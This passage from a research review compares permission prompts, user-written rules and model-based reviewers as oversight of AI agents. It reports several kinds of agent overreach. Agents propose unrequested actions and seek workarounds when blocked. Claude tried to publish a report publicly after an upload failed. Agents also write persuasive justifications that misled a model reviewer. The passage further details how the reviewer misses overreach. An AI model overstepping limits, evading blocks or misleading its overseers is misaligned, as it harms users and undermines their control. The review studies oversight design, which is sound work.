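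Whether fewer prompts make people more careful is a separate question. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed the same 18 actions to everyone, and seven of them went beyond what the user had requested.

One group approved or refused every action. Another saw only the actions a model had not already approved. A third group set a rule in advance (allow, ask or never) for each of four categories, such as spending money.

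| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when prompted | Unrequested actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Model approves routine actions | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The model removed eight harmless prompts and kept the prompts for all seven unrequested actions. Unrequested actions then made up 70 per cent of each person's prompts instead of 39 per cent, but people were no more likely to refuse them, and the small difference in refusals could be due to chance. People spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8, perhaps because the remaining decisions were harder. There is no sign that fewer, better-targeted prompts improved their decisions.

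The group that set rules did worse mainly because it postponed the decisions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions when the prompts appeared. That figure leaves out some of the most cautious choices, because participants who chose "never" saw no prompts for that category of action. But 148 of 245 unrequested actions (60 per cent) still went ahead when those the rules allowed or blocked automatically are included. Perhaps setting rules made people feel already protected, although Yan's experiment can't establish the reason.

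Yan added some participants to this group after the original random assignment, but the result was similar without them. A larger limitation is that participants spent only about two minutes making decisions, which had no real consequences. Fatigue had little time to build up, so the study can't show how a developer used to hundreds of prompts a day would respond to only ten. At Johns Hopkins Bayview, where clinicians had been receiving alerts for much longer, removing many of them didn't improve responses to the duplicate-drug alerts that remained. Fewer prompts save time, but neither study found that people made better use of the remaining ones.

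### Bypasses, delays and blocked agents

Users avoid permission prompts in several ways. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) to run without a prompt. At least about half of those users had rules broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission prompts.

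Trębacz and colleagues report similar behaviour at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python", the name of a programming language. This rule permits more than it may seem to, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A user who writes it to avoid harmless prompts also stops seeing the important ones.

These workarounds are responses to soft stops, so they test the prediction about hard blocks only indirectly. They do suggest that interruptions repeated many times a day can lead people to workarounds even when each one is easy to dismiss. An unanswered prompt can also halt a long task for hours. Claude Code has a stronger block on actions such as sending secrets outside the company. Users can go ahead only by leaving auto mode or running the command themselves. Anthropic doesn't report how often users do either, or how often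 the block delays legitimate work.

When an agent's action is blocked, the agent itself may also look for a workaround. In the Philadelphia hard-stop trial, some clinicians abandoned a necessary order and apparently forgot about it, but a blocked agent is more likely to try something else. This can work well. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative to more than half of its refused actions.

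An agent that fails at one action may also try a more harmful one. When Claude failed to upload a report to one of Anthropic's internal drives, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt. Anthropic now makes Claude Code return to manual approval after auto mode refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A hospital's hard stop usually doesn't need such a limit, because few doctors will try that many ways to place the same order.

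### Purchases and price changes

There is much less evidence on purchases than on coding. In Anthropic's data from other companies' use of its models, software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions, while finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few per cent at most.

Yan's simulated day included two purchases nobody had requested, $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 12 approved the insurance and 11 approved the pass. Of the 35 people who set rules, 31 had chosen "ask" for spending, and 19 of those 31 approved each purchase. Participants might have been more careful with their own money.

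A spending limit replaces some approval prompts with a default. Suppose a travel app lets its agent spend up to $50 without asking. A $12 purchase goes through unless the user steps in, just as a recommended price takes effect under auto-accept. The clinical evidence suggests that many users will leave the limit at $50 because they have no firm view about the right number. A company that earns commission on each sale would have a reason to set a high default.

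The limit also allows purchases based on their price, regardless of whether the user wanted them. If she has requested a $40 taxi to the airport, a $50 limit allows it, but also allows the insurance and the lounge pass, which she never requested and which together cost $37. A $10 limit would interrupt all three purchases. Yan suggests more specific rules based on the recipient, purpose or amount, which could allow the taxi without allowing the extras.

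Preset approvals can be too broad in the same way. OpenAI lets Codex users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. If a shopping agent offered the same choice, approving one purchase for the session could also approve ten more that the user hasn't seen. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that designers should explicitly choose a form of oversight for financial transfers. For example, they could show the user the whole plan before the agent spends anything, or ask for confirmation at the moment of payment.

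Limits on single actions are especially weak for price changes because agents act quickly. An agent that may raise a price by 1 per cent at a time could raise it by 22 per cent in 20 steps, perhaps within an hour. A limit on the total change per day or week, like the weekly limit in RealPage's auto-accept setting, would prevent this.

At Adobe, agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries. The agents run in auto mode. Engineers review the finished changes, so they can see the resulting prices together, which a series of permission prompts would not allow. But an engineer may still miss a plausible wrong price, as participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed errors when the checks passed.

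### Long sequences and agents' own explanations

Some dangers become visible only over several steps. An agent might ask to create a file containing a short program and, half an hour later, ask to run it. The second prompt may show little more than the file's name, so the developer would have to remember or reopen the program she approved earlier to judge the request. A drug-interaction alert is easier to assess because it names both drugs. Auto mode's reviewing model addresses this problem by checking what the agent put in the file.

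Agents can also write persuasive explanations for their own requests. An agent that has misunderstood what a folder contains can still write a fluent paragraph about why deleting it is safe. That is harder to recognize as a bad reason than the "CCCC" entered in Riyadh, which a colleague could tell at once was not a real reason.

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from auto mode's reviewing model, which sees only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. When engineers also included the agent's messages and tool output, the reviewer did worse on a set of actions in which agents had overstepped. This shows that an agent's account of its actions can mislead a model reviewer, but only suggests that it might mislead people too. A trial could test the effect on people by showing half the users the agent's explanation and the other half a neutral description of the same action.

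None of these studies required users to justify their approvals, so the prediction about reason boxes rests on the clinical trials. A reason box is more likely to fail with agents, because a developer could ask the agent to write the reason. Requiring justifications also seemed to work best when doctors could cancel a needless test without having to do anything else, but a developer who refuses a command usually still has a bug to fix.

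### When another model does the reviewing

Many users no longer have to approve each action. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. If users treat this setting as clinicians treat yes-or-no defaults, most will keep it, and Anthropic's choice of default will largely determine whether a person or a model reviews the agent's actions.

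The reviewing model avoids some human weaknesses. For example, its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer in the study with 1,053 testers. But in an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that the model wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

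In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode could be worse for people who carefully check every action. The later results from the testers suggest that such people are rare, but the company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

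Data from real use also favour auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is less convincing because users chose their own mode, so they may have used the two modes for different work, and because a model graded the harm.

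When a model reviews an agent's actions, people have very few left to decide on. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and the reviewing model approved another 713. It refused seven, and the agent found a safer alternative for four of them. That left three requests for a person instead of 720. Each of the three deserves much more attention than a routine prompt, but being rare may not be enough to get it that attention. Alerts were also rare in Strom's painkiller trial, and clinicians still went ahead with most of the orders.
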